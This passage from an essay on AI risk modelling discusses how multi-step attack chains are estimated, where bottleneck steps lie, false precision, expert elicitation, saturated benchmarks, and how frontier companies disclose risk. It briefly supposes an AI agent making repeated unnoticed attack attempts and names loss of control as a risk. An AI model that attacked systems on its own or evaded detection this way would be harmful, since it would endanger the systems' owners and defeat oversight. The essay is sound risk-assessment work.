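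A defender can halve the attack's overall chance of success by halving the chance at any of the four steps, so the easiest place to interrupt it may be one of the strong steps. Developers can use the bottleneck mainly to decide what to test and which kind of help to withhold. If AI raised the chance of success at the weak step to 90%, the whole attack would succeed about 66% of the time, nine times as often as before and far more often than any improvement to the other steps could achieve.

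The weak step can also change. Once the third step reached 90%, all four steps would be equally easy and none would be a bottleneck, so a developer that kept testing only the third would be using an outdated diagnosis.

### False precision and expert guesses

A figure like 7.3% can make a guess look like a measurement. If the chance at the weak step is somewhere between 2% and 30%, the total is somewhere between 1.5% and 22%. A company that wanted to keep the risk below 5% could not tell from this range whether it had succeeded.

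Unlike the word "moderate", a range would make the uncertainty visible. Cox showed with risk matrices that replacing numbers with broad categories can hide large differences. Some conclusions are more reliable than the total itself. For example, doubling the chance at the weak step doubles the total whether that chance starts at 2% or 30%. A rough model can therefore be useful for choosing which ability to test, even if it is a poor guide to whether a release is safe.

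Dependence on expert judgment is a more serious problem. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* acknowledges that early AI risk models must rely heavily on experts because many of the risks have no precedent. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants, and says modelers should later be able to rely on experts less.

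The nuclear comparison supports using experts but does not show that their estimates about AI will be as good. Engineers can check many of their assumptions about a reactor against records of how pumps and valves fail. Among AI risks, cyberattacks are relatively easy to model because they happen often, so researchers can gather baseline data. A model of loss of control would have no such baseline, and almost every number in it would be an expert's opinion.

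The Future of Life Institute observes a further difficulty: as AI models improve, they increasingly score close to the maximum on capability benchmarks. Suppose two models both score 98% on a hacking test, but only one can break into well-defended systems. A risk estimate based on the test would be almost the same for both. The researchers would need a harder test and new expert estimates to go with it.

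### Attacks that nobody included

Even when the estimate for each step is correct, the overall risk can be wrong if the model of the attack leaves out what actually happens. The four-step example assumes that each attacker gets only one attempt at the weak step, with a 10% chance of success. If an AI agent can make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of getting through that step rises to 65%, and the whole attack succeeds about 47% of the time.

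SaferAI's cyber risk models also concern misuse by people, so even a perfectly accurate estimate from them would have excluded the Hugging Face breach. A plain list with an entry for AI models that attack on their own would at least have prompted someone to ask about such attacks.

The best reply is that an explicit model is easier to correct than a general impression. An outsider who sees that the model allows only one attempt can add the other nine and recalculate. Companies can also search for surprises and add what they find to the model. SaferAI's criteria include this, but none of the twelve companies scored above 10% for using red-teaming results in its risk models.

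SaferAI's criteria allow companies to remove dangerous details from a risk model before publishing it, because the full version could help criminals. But the bottleneck may be both the most dangerous detail and the most important one to check. A company could let qualified outsiders examine the private version and publish their conclusions, as METR has done with some of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

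### Have companies published such estimates?

No frontier company appears to have published a range of expected harm calculated from the steps of an attack. Stelling and colleagues found no probability or severity scores for risk models in any of the twelve frameworks. NVIDIA came fairly close with a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to connect it to particular scenarios.

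Later documents go further but don't give comparable figures. Anthropic's Risk Reports divide the risk from misalignment into factors but describe their sizes mostly in words. OpenAI's governance framework covers estimating the probability and severity of three of its four risks. The EU Code accepts very coarse estimates, so it gives companies little reason to build a detailed model.

Companies may have better estimates that they keep private, and they have a reason not to publish them. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability. A developer that announced a 1% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would give regulators and future plaintiffs a number to use against it.

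A company could start with relative estimates, such as how much a new AI model increases the expected harm from a particular attack compared with its predecessor. These would depend less on the uncertain baseline. The company could not use them to judge whether the total risk was acceptable, but it could see which risk was growing fastest and which step was responsible.
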